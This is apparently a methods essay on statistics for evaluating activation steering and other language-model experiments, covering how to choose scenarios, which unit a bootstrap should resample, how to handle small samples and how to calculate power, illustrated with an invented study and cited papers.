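Researchers who write their own scenarios usually try them out first, and they may be tempted to drop the ones where steering has no effect. In the invented study, the true effects have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.20 across scenarios. If the effects follow a normal distribution and the researchers keep only scenarios with a positive effect, the mean doubles to 0.20. The standard deviation falls to 0.14, which narrows the confidence interval. If the true mean were zero, the same filter would produce a mean of 0.16.

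Dropping scenarios where the model already favours the target seems more defensible, since steering has no room to raise the score there. The claim then covers only scenarios where the score can still rise. Dropping scenarios also creates a bias if the researchers reuse the unsteered responses they used to choose which ones to keep. Suppose the true unsteered score is the same in every scenario, and the researchers collect five unsteered responses per scenario, each with a variance of 0.10, then keep the half of the scenarios with the lowest scores. By chance alone, the unsteered scores in that half would be about 0.11 too low, making the estimated steering effect about 0.11 too high. Collecting new unsteered responses for the scenarios they keep would remove this bias.

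Pres and colleagues also concentrate on cases where the unsteered model shows little of the target behaviour, but they avoid the problem. They measure the probability the model assigns to fixed texts, which doesn't vary from one sample to the next.

### When a few scenarios are enough

When an effect is large and appears in every scenario, a few scenarios are often enough to support a claim about the average. If the effects in five independent scenarios average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.20, the 95% confidence interval is 0.35 to 0.85, which leaves the exact size uncertain but not the direction. Similarly, in the brain scans, the difference between faces and shapes survived the correction, while the much smaller one between anger and fear didn't.

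Consistent results across scenarios are also evidence that steering is dependable. If steering backfired in 31% of scenarios, as in the invented study with a normal distribution, ten random scenarios would all have positive effects only 2.5% of the time. Ten out of ten would therefore be a good reason to believe that steering backfired less often than that. Five out of five would be much less convincing, because it would happen 16% of the time.

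But even ten successes in ten scenarios don't show that steering works in every scenario. If it failed in a quarter of them, ten successes in a row would still occur about 6% of the time. Exceptions are plausible because steering vectors have often pushed answers the wrong way. Braun therefore measures both the average effect size and the share of questions on which steering has the opposite of its intended effect.

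The scenarios also need to differ enough to count as separate evidence. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, gives the example of a study of moral reasoning that uses only variants of the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Ten successes on such variants might provide little more evidence than one. The psychologists Wells and Windschitl argued in 1999 that researchers need several examples of a category whenever its members may differ.

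Finally, the researchers need to choose the scenarios and the steering strength before they see the results. If steering works in 69% of scenarios, a team that tries 30 will typically get about 21 successes and can pick the ten it reports from those.

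## Which unit should a bootstrap resample?

Researchers often calculate confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the existing data. A bootstrap that draws single responses still makes the mistake of counting them as independent, and in the invented study it again gives an interval of 0.07 to 0.13. A bootstrap should draw whatever a new study would replace. For a claim about other scenarios, that means drawing whole scenarios. If the claim also covers other wordings of the instruction, it means drawing wordings too.

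### How a bootstrap works

Repeating a study many times with new scenarios would show directly how much its average varies. A bootstrap imitates this by treating the study's existing scenarios as the whole population. The eight made-up steering effects used earlier to explain the standard error can serve as an example: 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 and −0.1.

1. Pick one of the eight at random, write it down and put it back. Do this eight times.
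2. Average the eight numbers.
3. Repeat both steps 10,000 times.
4. Sort the 10,000 averages, then discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

Some scenarios will appear more than once in a draw and others not at all. One draw might be 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, which averages 0.25. Another might average 0.12. The middle 95% of the 10,000 averages gives the 95% percentile interval, and their standard deviation estimates the standard error.

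These averages centre on the study's own average, 0.2, rather than the true one, so a bootstrap can show how precise an estimate is but can't improve it (*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, 2014). If all eight scenarios happened to be easy to steer, every draw would contain only easy-to-steer scenarios.

### Four ways to resample the same data

The invented study has 1,000 steering effects, from 10 scenarios with 4 wordings each and 25 repeated samples per combination. The four versions of the bootstrap below differ only in what they resample. For each, researchers repeat the steps 10,000 times and take the percentile interval.

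The response-level bootstrap ignores where each effect came from:

```
draw 1,000 effects from all 1,000, with replacement
record their average
```

Every draw contains roughly 100 effects from each scenario, so the mix of scenarios hardly changes. This version therefore misses nearly all the uncertainty due to scenarios and wordings.

The cluster bootstrap draws whole scenarios:

```
draw 10 scenarios from the 10, with replacement
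take all 100 effects from each scenario drawn
record the average
```

A scenario drawn twice counts twice. The averages now vary because steering works better in some scenarios than in others. But every draw contains the same four wordings in equal proportions, so this variation doesn't include differences between wordings that affect all scenarios alike.

The hierarchical bootstrap adds a second stage:

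```
draw 10 scenarios from the 10, with replacement
for each scenario drawn:
    draw 100 effects from its 100, with replacement
record the average
```

It also misses those differences between wordings. The two-way bootstrap includes them:

```
draw 10 scenarios from the 10, with replacement
draw 4 wordings from the 4, with replacement
for each scenario drawn and each wording drawn:
    take all 25 effects for that combination
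record the average
```

If one draw includes the residency dilemma twice and a certain instruction three times, the 25 effects for that combination each count six times.

The table shows the standard error each version of the bootstrap would typically give, calculated from the study's variance components. The correct standard error for generalizing to other scenarios and wordings is 0.071.

| Bootstrap | Standard error | Interval, either side of the average | What it leaves out |
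|---|---|---|---|
| Response-level | 0.016 | 0.031 | Nearly all variation from scenarios, wordings and their combinations |
| Cluster | 0.063 | 0.124 | Variation from wordings |
| Hierarchical | 0.065 | 0.127 | Variation from wordings |
| Two-way | 0.072 | 0.140 | Nothing entirely, but it overcounts some variation |

Researchers can also keep all ten scenarios in every draw and resample only the responses within them. That gives a standard error of 0.014, which is right for a claim about these ten scenarios and four wordings. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, likewise separate uncertainty about a benchmark's own average from uncertainty about unseen tasks.

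McCullagh (2000), in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays*, compared six ways of resampling grouped data. Resampling whole groups gave the most accurate variance estimate for the overall average. That estimate is only slightly too small: it is (b − 1)/b of the true variance, where b is the number of groups, or 9/10 with ten scenarios. Adding a second stage of resampling made the estimate too large, and ignoring the groups made it far too small, no matter how much data there was.

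#### Which level comes first

A hierarchical bootstrap can still understate variance if it treats shared conditions as separate ones. *GraSP* (2026), a study of how AI agents combine skills, compares methods over three runs of the same tasks. Each bootstrap draw resamples the three runs, then resamples tasks within each. If every run gets its own selection of tasks, as this description implies, an unusually easy task may appear often in one run and not at all in another. The effects of easy and hard tasks then partly cancel out across runs, which couldn't happen in the real study because every run used the same tasks. This makes the variance due to tasks about three times too small. Drawing tasks first and keeping all the runs of each would avoid the problem.

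The same applies to a steering study that reuses four instructions across all scenarios. Resampling instructions separately within each scenario would treat them as if each scenario had its own four.

#### Keeping steered and unsteered scores together

All four versions above draw steering effects, so each steered score stays paired with the unsteered score from the same scenario. If researchers instead drew scenarios separately for the steered and unsteered averages, the baseline differences between scenarios, which subtraction had removed, would add to the error again. If scenario averages have a variance of 0.09 in both conditions, the scenarios' contribution to the error variance would rise from 0.004 to (0.09 + 0.09)/10 = 0.018. *GraSP* avoids this by evaluating both methods on the same runs and tasks in every draw.

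### Why crossed data have no exact bootstrap

The two-way bootstrap also has a flaw. McCullagh proved that when rows and columns are crossed, as scenarios and wordings are here, no resampling scheme of the kind he studied gives a consistent estimate of the variance of an average, meaning one that converges to the true value as the data grow.

In a large table, the two-way bootstrap counts the variation specific to single combinations of scenario and wording, including chance variation, three times. Each scenario's average partly reflects this variation, so drawing scenarios captures it once. Drawing wordings captures it again, and the combinations of the two capture it a third time. If scenarios and wordings made no difference, the estimated variance would be three times too large and the interval about 1.7 times too wide.

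Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, showed that this error is usually mild, even when many combinations are missing and some rows are more variable than others. Resampling single observations can be far worse. In a Netflix data set of over 100 million ratings, a typical rating shares its film with about 56,200 others, and a bootstrap over single ratings understates the variance due to films by about that factor. In the invented study, the corresponding factor for scenarios is about 100.

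The two-way result for the invented study, 0.072, is very close to the correct 0.071, but this is partly luck:

| Source | Correct contribution to variance | Two-way bootstrap, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 0.00400 | 0.00360 |
| Wordings | 0.00063 | 0.00047 |
| Combinations and repeated samples | 0.00045 | 0.00105 |
| Total | 0.00508 | 0.00512 |

The first two are too small because there are only ten scenarios and four wordings. The third is more than twice as large as it should be. With other components, these errors wouldn't cancel as closely.

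*Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2011) extends the method to any number of crossed facets, which would allow a study to resample models as well. Each scenario, wording and model gets a random weight, and each response counts in proportion to the product of its weights. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) shows that, under certain conditions, the two-way bootstrap becomes valid as the number of groups grows. Menzel, in *Bootstrap with Cluster-Dependence in Two or More Dimensions*, proposes a version that adapts to the data, but proves that no method can be uniformly reliable for two-way data, so however large the data set, any method will be unreliable under some patterns of dependence.

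For a steering study, having only four wordings is a more immediate problem than these theorems. Resampling four wordings gives little information about others. It may be more honest to treat the wordings as fixed and limit the claim to them.

### Why resampling can't rescue a tiny set

With only ten scenarios, even a bootstrap that draws the right unit gives an interval that is too narrow. The ten scenario averages in the invented study have an expected variance of 0.0445. The cluster bootstrap gives:

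1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.0445 / 10) = 0.124

A t interval, which corrects for having estimated the variance from only ten averages, gives:

2.26 × √(0.0445 / 10) = 0.151

The bootstrap interval therefore runs from −0.02 to 0.22 and the t interval from −0.05 to 0.25. Part of the difference in width comes from the factor of 0.9, which arises because the bootstrap measures the spread of the ten scenarios around their own average, and this is always a little less than their spread around the true average. The rest comes from using 1.96 instead of 2.26, the multiplier for 9 degrees of freedom (one less than the number of scenarios).

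If scenario effects are normally distributed, this kind of percentile interval contains the true average about 90% of the time instead of 95%, even when the claim covers only the four wordings in the study. When the claim extends to other wordings, the rate falls to about 88% for the percentile interval and about 94% for the t interval. Neither interval accounts for the variance between wordings, Vw, and this does little harm here only because Vw is small.

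Adding a second stage doesn't help much either. In the invented study, the hierarchical bootstrap recovers less than half of the missing tenth of the variance, because averaging 100 effects per scenario already removes most of the chance variation that the second stage adds.

#### More draws add no information

Each bootstrap draw resamples the same ten scenarios with replacement, so there are only 92,378 possible combinations, ignoring order. Running a million draws instead of 10,000 would estimate the distribution over those combinations more precisely, but it would add no information about other scenarios.

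Randomness in the bootstrap draws changes the estimated standard error by about 2% with 1,000 draws and 0.7% with 10,000. Which ten scenarios are used typically changes the estimate by about 24%, and adding more draws doesn't reduce that.

The bootstrap also can't reveal effects that occur only in scenarios missing from the sample. Suppose steering backfires badly in 5% of scenarios. About 60% of random sets of ten scenarios would include none of them, and no bootstrap draw from those sets would include one either.

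#### When every scenario gives the same result

The bootstrap is most misleading when steering succeeds in every scenario. If steering changes the score from 0 to 1 in all ten scenarios, every resample averages exactly 1, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. The usual standard error formula also gives zero.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested confidence intervals on simulated benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual formula for these intervals when samples are large. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, despite using 10,000 draws each. When questions came in related groups, intervals that accounted for the groups still contained the true accuracy too rarely in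 small data sets.

Two alternatives worked well for independent questions with right or wrong answers. One is the Wilson interval, a formula that gives an interval that doesn't shrink to zero width when every answer is right. The other is a Bayesian interval, which starts from a prior, a distribution of how plausible each possible accuracy is before seeing any data, and updates it with the results.

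The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval that treats all success rates as equally plausible beforehand both suit a claim about how often steering works. If steering succeeds in ten of ten independent scenarios, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is 72% to 100%, and the Bayesian interval is almost the same. These formulas don't apply directly to the average steering effect, because it isn't a proportion and can be negative.

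### Calculating the interval without resampling

Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the estimate or the way of sampling is complicated. For questions that come in groups, he recommends clustered standard errors, which add up the deviations within each group before squaring them. If all the steering effects in a scenario are above average, their deviations reinforce each other instead of counting as independent errors. The formula for paired differences is

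standard error = (1/N) × √(sum over scenarios of (sum of d − average)²)

where the inner sum covers all the effects d in one scenario and N is the total number of effects. In the invented study, this gives 0.063, the same as the cluster bootstrap and without any random drawing.

Miller calculated clustered standard errors for three real tests. On DROP, which has about 16 questions per reading passage, the clustered errors were 3.05 times the naive standard errors. On MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, the ratio was 1.88. On RACE-H, which has only about three questions per passage, it was 1.10.

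However, the formula has the same small-sample problem as the cluster bootstrap. Anglin (2026) shows how serious this can be in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*. In her simulations, between 5 and 50 people, who correspond to scenarios here, each wrote about 30 texts. A program classified 90% of the texts correctly on average but did better with some people than others. Intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true accuracy only about 65% of the time. Intervals from the ordinary cluster bootstrap contained it less than 90% of the time with fewer than 20 people, and never reached 95% with any number of people tested.

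With 20 people, these methods came closer:

| Method | How often a 95% interval contained the true value |
|---|---|
| Cluster bootstrap with an artificial extra person | 91.7% |
| Formula adjusted for grouping | 93.0% |
| Formula adjusted for grouping and number of people | 94.7% |
| Hierarchical bootstrap with an artificial extra person | 94.7% |

The artificial person has one text classified correctly and one incorrectly, which prevents intervals of zero width. The hierarchical bootstrap did better than the cluster bootstrap here because its extra variance made up for the cluster bootstrap's shortfall. With only three texts per person, the hierarchical bootstrap's intervals were too wide. Anglin recommends a fully adjusted formula where one is available.

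#### Models of the variance

A mixed model estimates the variance of scenarios, wordings and combinations separately, so it avoids the two-way bootstrap's triple counting. For the invented study, it would give a standard error of about 0.071. Satterthwaite's approximation, a standard small-sample correction, gives about 10 degrees of freedom and an interval of 0.16 either side of the average, or −0.06 to 0.26. This interval is wider than any of the bootstrap intervals and is the most suitable for a claim about other scenarios and wordings. However, it still depends on an estimate of Vw from only four wordings. If the software estimates Vw as zero, the interval again leaves out the uncertainty from wordings.

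Bootstrapping can still be useful for estimating the standard errors of variance components, if it uses the corrections in Brennan (2022). Brennan finds no advantage in using it to estimate the components themselves.

A Bayesian hierarchical model also estimates each source of variation, but starts from priors for the average and the variances. These priors stop a small sample from producing a variance estimate of exactly zero because few of its scenarios differed. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) adds that such a model can include correlations between tasks, which an ordinary bootstrap over tasks ignores. However, the model takes more computation, and its priors are difficult to choose. With ten scenarios, the prior for Vs can noticeably affect the width of the interval, so researchers should report how the result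 changes under other reasonable priors.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares a Bayesian model with the cluster bootstrap on a test of AI agents. The Bayesian model's estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. That stability is useful, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a strong prior can keep an estimate close to the same wrong value.

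### How much the unit has mattered in practice

D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, tested a hierarchical bootstrap for agents that operate phone apps. Their benchmark has 387 scenarios in 15 apps, and each scenario can appear with different data, visual themes and starting screens. In simulations based on real results, they added one level of resampling at a time:

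| What the bootstrap resampled | How often a 95% interval contained the true value |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts only | 17% |
| Attempts and app configurations | 56% |
| Attempts, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

Varying the configurations without resampling the scenarios helped, but not nearly enough. The 95% figure came from a benchmark with hundreds of scenarios, so it doesn't show that the method would work with ten. D'Oro and colleagues also kept the same 15 apps in every draw because they had chosen those apps deliberately, so the claim applies only to them. In the real results, the intervals for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlapped broadly, while GPT-5.4 remained clearly behind.

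The effect was smaller in *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which compared four models' research proposals. Each of 200 groups of papers led to six comparisons, one for every pair of models. Resampling the 200 groups instead of the 1,200 comparisons made the intervals 11% to 27% wider, but the ranking of the models was the same in all 10,000 draws either way. Resampling by group was unlikely to change the ranking because there were many groups, few comparisons in each and large gaps between models.

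*Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a huge number of conversations, but one of its comparisons included only five pairings of models. Resampling pairings first and then conversations made the intervals about 1.5 times as wide as resampling conversations alone. Even these wider intervals are probably too narrow, because with five independent groups, a t interval for an average is typically about 1.6 times as wide as a cluster bootstrap's percentile interval.

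The largest change comes from a study of activation steering. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered models away from the tool a request called for and toward another. The 15 tools gave 15 × 14 = 210 combinations of original and target tool. Steering succeeded in 56% to 78% of them, depending on the model, with Wilson intervals of about ±5 to 7 percentage points.

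But each request and each target tool appeared in 14 combinations, so the 210 results weren't independent. When Wu and colleagues resampled the target tools, the intervals grew to about 20 points on either side. Success depended heavily on the target. Four tools had names beginning with "get", and this form of steering affected only the first part of the name, so a request for any other tool could be steered to at most one of those four.

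The wider intervals still strongly support the conclusion that steering works, because without steering the models named the target in at most 1% of combinations, far below the lower end of those intervals. The exact success rate is much less certain. The wider intervals also don't show whether one model is easier to steer than another, because all the models faced the same tools. That comparison requires an interval for the difference between two models, calculated with both models' results for each target kept together.

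#### Resampling families of scenarios

When several scenarios are variants of one another, even the scenario may be too small a unit to resample. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) steered models' activations to change how often the models proposed harmful actions with tools. They tested 40 scenarios, drawn from 19 families of related requests, in five languages with four random seeds, which gave 800 responses per condition. For the bootstrap, they resampled whole families, with all their translations and repeated responses, and compared steered and unsteered responses to the same scenario, language and seed.

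Resampling the 19 families supports a claim about new requests much better than treating the 800 responses, or even the 40 scenarios, as independent. If the families were equal in size, the percentile interval would be only about 9% narrower than a t interval.

Bonás and colleagues built their steering directions from a separate set of 35 scenarios and, as they point out, kept those directions fixed throughout the bootstrap. The intervals therefore apply only to those directions and don't include how much the directions would vary with other training scenarios. A claim about the method in general would have to account for that variation, so each bootstrap draw would need to resample the training families, rebuild the direction and test it again with new model responses.

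## How many scenarios does each kind of claim need?

Researchers can also use the variance formula before collecting data, to work out how many scenarios they need for a claim of a given precision. With the invented study's variance components, a claim about one tested scenario needs no other scenarios. A claim about the average over new scenarios needs about 60, if the researchers use ten wordings of the steering instruction. A claim that steering backfires in fewer than 1% of scenarios needs 299 scenarios with no reversals.

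### Power

The power of a study is the probability that it will find a statistically significant effect if there really is an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. An average is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of studies to get past that line, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, so

largest acceptable standard error = true effect / 2.80

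Detecting an effect of 0.10 requires a standard error of at most 0.0357, or an error variance of at most 0.00127. The invented study's standard error for new scenarios and wordings was 0.071, twice that limit. Its power was about 29%, so about seven in ten such studies would miss a real effect of 0.10. Unlimited repeated samples would raise the power only to 30%.

### The tested scenarios alone

If the claim covers only the scenarios and wordings in the test, both are fixed, and chance variation between responses is the only source of error:

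number of response pairs = Ve / 0.00127 = 0.20 / 0.00127 ≈ 157

Each pair is one steered and one unsteered response. If all 157 pairs come from the residency dilemma, they support a claim about that dilemma. Four pairs for each of the invented study's 40 combinations, 160 in total, support a claim about the average over those combinations. A claim that extends to other wordings of the instruction in the same ten scenarios takes 13 pairs per combination, or 520 in total.

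When only repeated samples matter, researchers can use fewer of them by distributing them unevenly across scenarios. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI evaluations need a theory of capability, recommends sampling each question in proportion to the standard deviation of its results. Researchers can estimate those standard deviations from a small first round. For example, if the standard deviation were 0.6 in half the scenarios and 0.2 in the other half, the average variance would still be 0.20, but 126 pairs would give the same precision as 157 distributed evenly.

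Some claims cover more than the tested scenarios but less than an unlimited population. For example, a company might test 100 dilemmas from a list of 200. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives a formula for such cases that multiplies the variance due to scenarios by the untested share of the list. Testing half the list therefore halves this term, and testing all of it removes the term.

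### An average over new scenarios

For a claim about scenarios and wordings in general, all the terms count. With one pair per combination, the number of scenarios is

ns = (Vs + (Vsw + Ve)/nw) / (0.00127 − Vw/nw)

The table gives the results for an effect of 0.10 and shows how they change if Vs, the variance of the steering effect across scenarios, is half or twice as large as in the invented study.

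| Wordings, each used in every scenario | Vs = 0.02 | Vs = 0.04 | Vs = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| 2 | about 5,200 | about 6,000 | about 7,700 |
| 4 | 112 | 143 | 205 |
| 10 | 41 | 60 | 99 |
| 20 | 27 | 44 | 79 |

Doubling Vs less than doubles the number of scenarios needed, because part of the numerator is chance variation. Using ten wordings instead of four requires fewer than half as many scenarios, with about the same number of response pairs (600 instead of 572).

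#### The wording floor

With one wording, the error variance can't fall below Vw, which is 0.0025. That is about twice the limit of 0.00127, so no number of scenarios is enough, and power would level off at 52%. Psychologists face the same problem when every participant sees the same few pictures. *Power contours* (2019) notes that the number of pictures and the variance between them limit power even with infinitely many participants.

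The floor matters more for smaller effects. Detecting an effect of 0.05 instead of 0.10 requires cutting the error variance to a quarter. With ten wordings, this raises the number of scenarios needed from 60 to 891. With four wordings, no number of scenarios is enough.

These figures are also calculated as if the variance components were known. After the usual small-sample correction, power with four wordings cannot exceed about 76%, even with unlimited scenarios. With ten wordings, the correction only raises the requirement from 60 scenarios to about 66. Kishore likewise recommends six to ten carefully checked paraphrases, which take little effort to write.

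Researchers who don't want to test other wordings can limit the claim to the one they used. Vw then drops out, and 197 scenarios with one pair each are enough.

#### A new wording for every scenario

The wording floor exists because the scenarios share their wordings. If every scenario has its own text and its own version of the instruction, all the sources of variation average out together, and the error variance is 0.2525/n for n scenarios. Detecting an effect of 0.10 then takes 199 scenarios with one pair each. That is over three times as many scenarios as the design with ten shared wordings needs, but a third as many responses.

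This design also makes the naive standard error correct, because the steering effects are independent. If the invented study's 1,000 effects came from 1,000 scenarios, each with its own wording, the standard error would be the naive 0.016. If the scenarios shared ten wordings, with each scenario using one, it would be 0.022. With a single wording, it would be 0.052.

With this design, however, researchers can't separate the sources of variation afterwards. A single pair is also weak evidence of whether steering worked in that scenario, so researchers can show that steering works on average but not how often it backfires.

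#### More scenarios can make a naive interval worse

Suppose researchers use one wording, calculate a naive interval from the spread across scenarios, and claim that it covers other wordings. With the invented study's components, the interval should contain the true average 95% of the time, but it actually does so this often:

| Scenarios | How often a 95% interval contains the true average |
|---|---|
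| 10 | 94% |
| 100 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 15% |

Adding scenarios narrows the interval but doesn't reduce the error from the choice of wording. With ten scenarios, the interval is wide enough to hide that error.

Messing simulated this for ordinary evaluations, using one randomly chosen wording, judge and temperature in each simulated study. The naive interval contained the true score 45% of the time with 20 items and 5% with 2,000. Messing had adjusted the sizes of the components so that each would have a visible effect, so these rates illustrate the mechanism and aren't typical. In real data, the rate depended on the task. Naive intervals from single configurations contained the overall average 93% of the time on MMLU, 80% on the AILuminate safety test and 49% when models rated how conservative texts were.

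#### Sixty scenarios from six templates

The calculations assume that each scenario is a separate draw. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used GSM-Symbolic, with its many variants of the same mathematics questions, to measure what happens when they aren't. Qiu kept the number of problems at 100 and varied how many templates they came from:

| Design | Standard deviation of the score |
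|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.7 points |
| 50 templates, 2 problems each | 3.9 points |
| 20 templates, 5 problems each | 6.6 points |
| 10 templates, 10 problems each | 9.2 points |

The model's success rates on problems from the same template had a correlation of about 0.74. With that correlation, going from five to ten problems per template reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

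If steering effects within a scenario family were as similar as that, 60 scenarios from six templates would count as about eight independent scenarios in the scenario term, since 60 / (1 + 9 × 0.74) = 7.8. The similarity may well be lower. In SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, tasks from the same code repository had a correlation of only about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. Researchers therefore need to estimate the correlation for their own scenarios.

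Ten families are too few to provide a good estimate on their own. On GSM-Symbolic with ten templates, intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score about half the time, and intervals from resampling whole templates contained it 85% of the time. Qiu instead widened the intervals that ignored the templates, using a correlation estimated from other questions, and these contained the true score 93% of the time.

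### Steering that almost never backfires

A claim that steering rarely backfires is about a proportion, so the size of the average effect doesn't matter. If steering backfired in 5% of scenarios, the probability that it would backfire in none of n random scenarios would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. If steering doesn't backfire in any of 59 random scenarios, researchers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%.

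| Claim about the rate of reversals | Scenarios needed with no reversals | With one reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |

Researchers have to choose the number of scenarios in advance. If they planned 59, found a reversal and then added 34 more, the confidence level would be below 95%.

The table uses an exact calculation, which assumes nothing about the distribution of effects. Bowyer and colleagues find that exact intervals are generally wider than necessary. The difference is trivial here, since a Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally plausible beforehand requires 58 scenarios instead of 59.

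A much bigger problem is telling whether steering backfired in each scenario. Suppose every reversal has a true effect of −0.10, and the researchers collect five pairs per scenario. The standard error for one scenario is then 0.20, so 31% of the reversals look like successes. Fifty-nine apparent successes would only support a reversal rate below 7.2%, and it would take 86 to bring that bound back to 5%.

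Chance also produces false reversals. In a scenario where steering's true effect is to raise the score by 0.10, the effect measured from five pairs would be negative 31% of the time. Even if steering had this effect in all 59 scenarios, the researchers would need nearly 200 pairs in each, over 11,000 in total, for a 95% chance of seeing no reversal. If the effect were 0.30 in every scenario, 22 pairs in each would be enough. Showing that steering almost never lowers the score is therefore practical when its effect is strong and consistent, but takes a very large number of pairs when the effect is weak.

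### One method against another

To show that method A steers better than method B, researchers should test both on the same scenarios. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the required number:

N = (2.80 × SD of the paired differences / smallest difference worth detecting)²

For steering, each paired difference is A's effect minus B's effect in one scenario. Each effect is a steered score minus the same unsteered score, so the unsteered score cancels out, leaving A's steered score minus B's. The researchers therefore don't need unsteered responses for this comparison.

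Suppose both methods have a Vs of 0.04, and their effects have a correlation of 0.8 across scenarios because some scenarios are easy to steer by any method. The true difference between the methods then has a variance of 2 × 0.04 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.016 across scenarios. With ten responses per method and scenario, each with a variance of 0.10, chance adds 0.02 to that variance. To detect a difference of 0.05, the researchers need about 113 scenarios. If they tested the methods on separate sets, with ten pairs per scenario, they would need 377 scenarios for each method. These figures leave out variation from wording. If A is a prompt and B is a steering vector, differences between A's wordings don't cancel, so here too they leave some uncertainty that more scenarios can't remove.

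Standard tools make it easy to get the number wrong. Kotawala gives the example of two models that score 65% and 60% on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.30 between their results. The study needs 1,028 questions. Some calculators, including the popular G\*Power, return the number per group for separate samples. Multiplying that by one minus the correlation, a plausible but incorrect adjustment for pairing, gives 515, half the number needed.

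Another common shortcut is to assume that observations are independent. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) used G\*Power to calculate that distinguishing rates of 50% and 57% would take 796 observations per condition. The study had repeated measurements, and the paper calls the calculation only an approximate benchmark. Comparing conditions on the same posts would reduce the number of observations needed. But if each condition had its own posts with ten responses to each, and responses to the same post had a correlation of 0.158, as in the invented study, the number would rise to about 1,900 per condition.

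Even a test with thousands of questions can be too small to detect small differences between models. Kotawala compared the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions. For four of the pairs, the test was too small to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. The number rose to six when Kotawala accounted for similarities between questions on the same subject.

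### How many samples per scenario?

Within a fixed budget, more samples per scenario mean fewer scenarios. Leaving wording aside, suppose each new scenario costs cs and each response pair costs cr. With r pairs per scenario, the total cost is ns(cs + r·cr), and the error variance is (Vs + Ve/r)/ns. Multiplying the two removes ns:

cost × variance = cs·Vs + cr·Ve + r·cr·Vs + cs·Ve/r

The first two terms don't depend on r. The third grows with r and the fourth shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives

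r = √((cs/cr) × (Ve/Vs))

In the invented study, Ve/Vs is 5. If a scenario costs as much as a response pair, which is plausible when a language model writes the scenarios, the best number of pairs per scenario is √5, or about 2. If a scenario costs 20 times as much, the best number is √100, or 10. The next table shows what the researchers could buy in the second case with a budget equal to the cost of 1,000 pairs.

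| Pairs per scenario | Scenarios they can afford | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 33 | 0.043 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 8 | 0.072 |

Anything between 5 and 20 pairs works almost equally well, so a rough estimate of the costs and variances will do.

Writing a scenario by hand may cost far more than collecting 20 pairs. Messing's 50,760 calls to judge models on AILuminate cost about $12. At that price, a scenario that cost one dollar to write would cost as much as 2,100 pairs, and the formula would give about 100 pairs per scenario, the number used in the invented study. Those calls returned only a number or a letter, so real advice would cost more. Collecting 100 pairs per scenario can therefore be sensible, but not as a substitute for more scenarios.

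#### Spending samples on wordings instead

Ten pairs from one scenario are more useful if each uses a different wording, because they then average out the effects of wording as well as chance. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a related study that varied the order of the answer options instead of the wording. With GPT-4, three samples with the options in different orders matched human judgments 62.5% of the time, slightly more than the 60.9% for six plain repeats at the same cost. *GYROval* also cites a model by Žatuchin in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised the generalizability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

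Messing used a D-study to compare 360 designs for AILuminate, starting from 141 items with one wording, one judge and no repeats. Using three wordings and three judges cut the standard error by 49% but required nine times as many scores. The full design, with five wordings, three judges and eight repeats, required 120 times as many scores as the starting point and reduced the standard error by only a few percent more. Much of the gain came from adding judges, which might help a steering study less because subtraction already cancels some of the differences between judges.

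Messing compared three ways of spending the same budget on a pool of 200 MMLU questions. The first was to ask each question three times with one wording, the second was to ask it once with one wording, and the third was to use the D-study to choose the numbers of questions, wordings and repeats. The two strategies with one wording stopped improving once they had used all 200 questions. The D-study strategy then added wordings and ended up with about half their error. Once a study has used every question in the pool, the choice of questions adds no error, and wording becomes one of the few things left to improve.

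### Is "a few hundred" a good rule?

In their title, Bowyer and colleagues warn against using the usual formula for confidence intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points. They say they left the number vague because there is no fixed point at which the formula becomes reliable. Their warning is about whether an interval is accurate, but an accurate interval can still be too wide to be useful.

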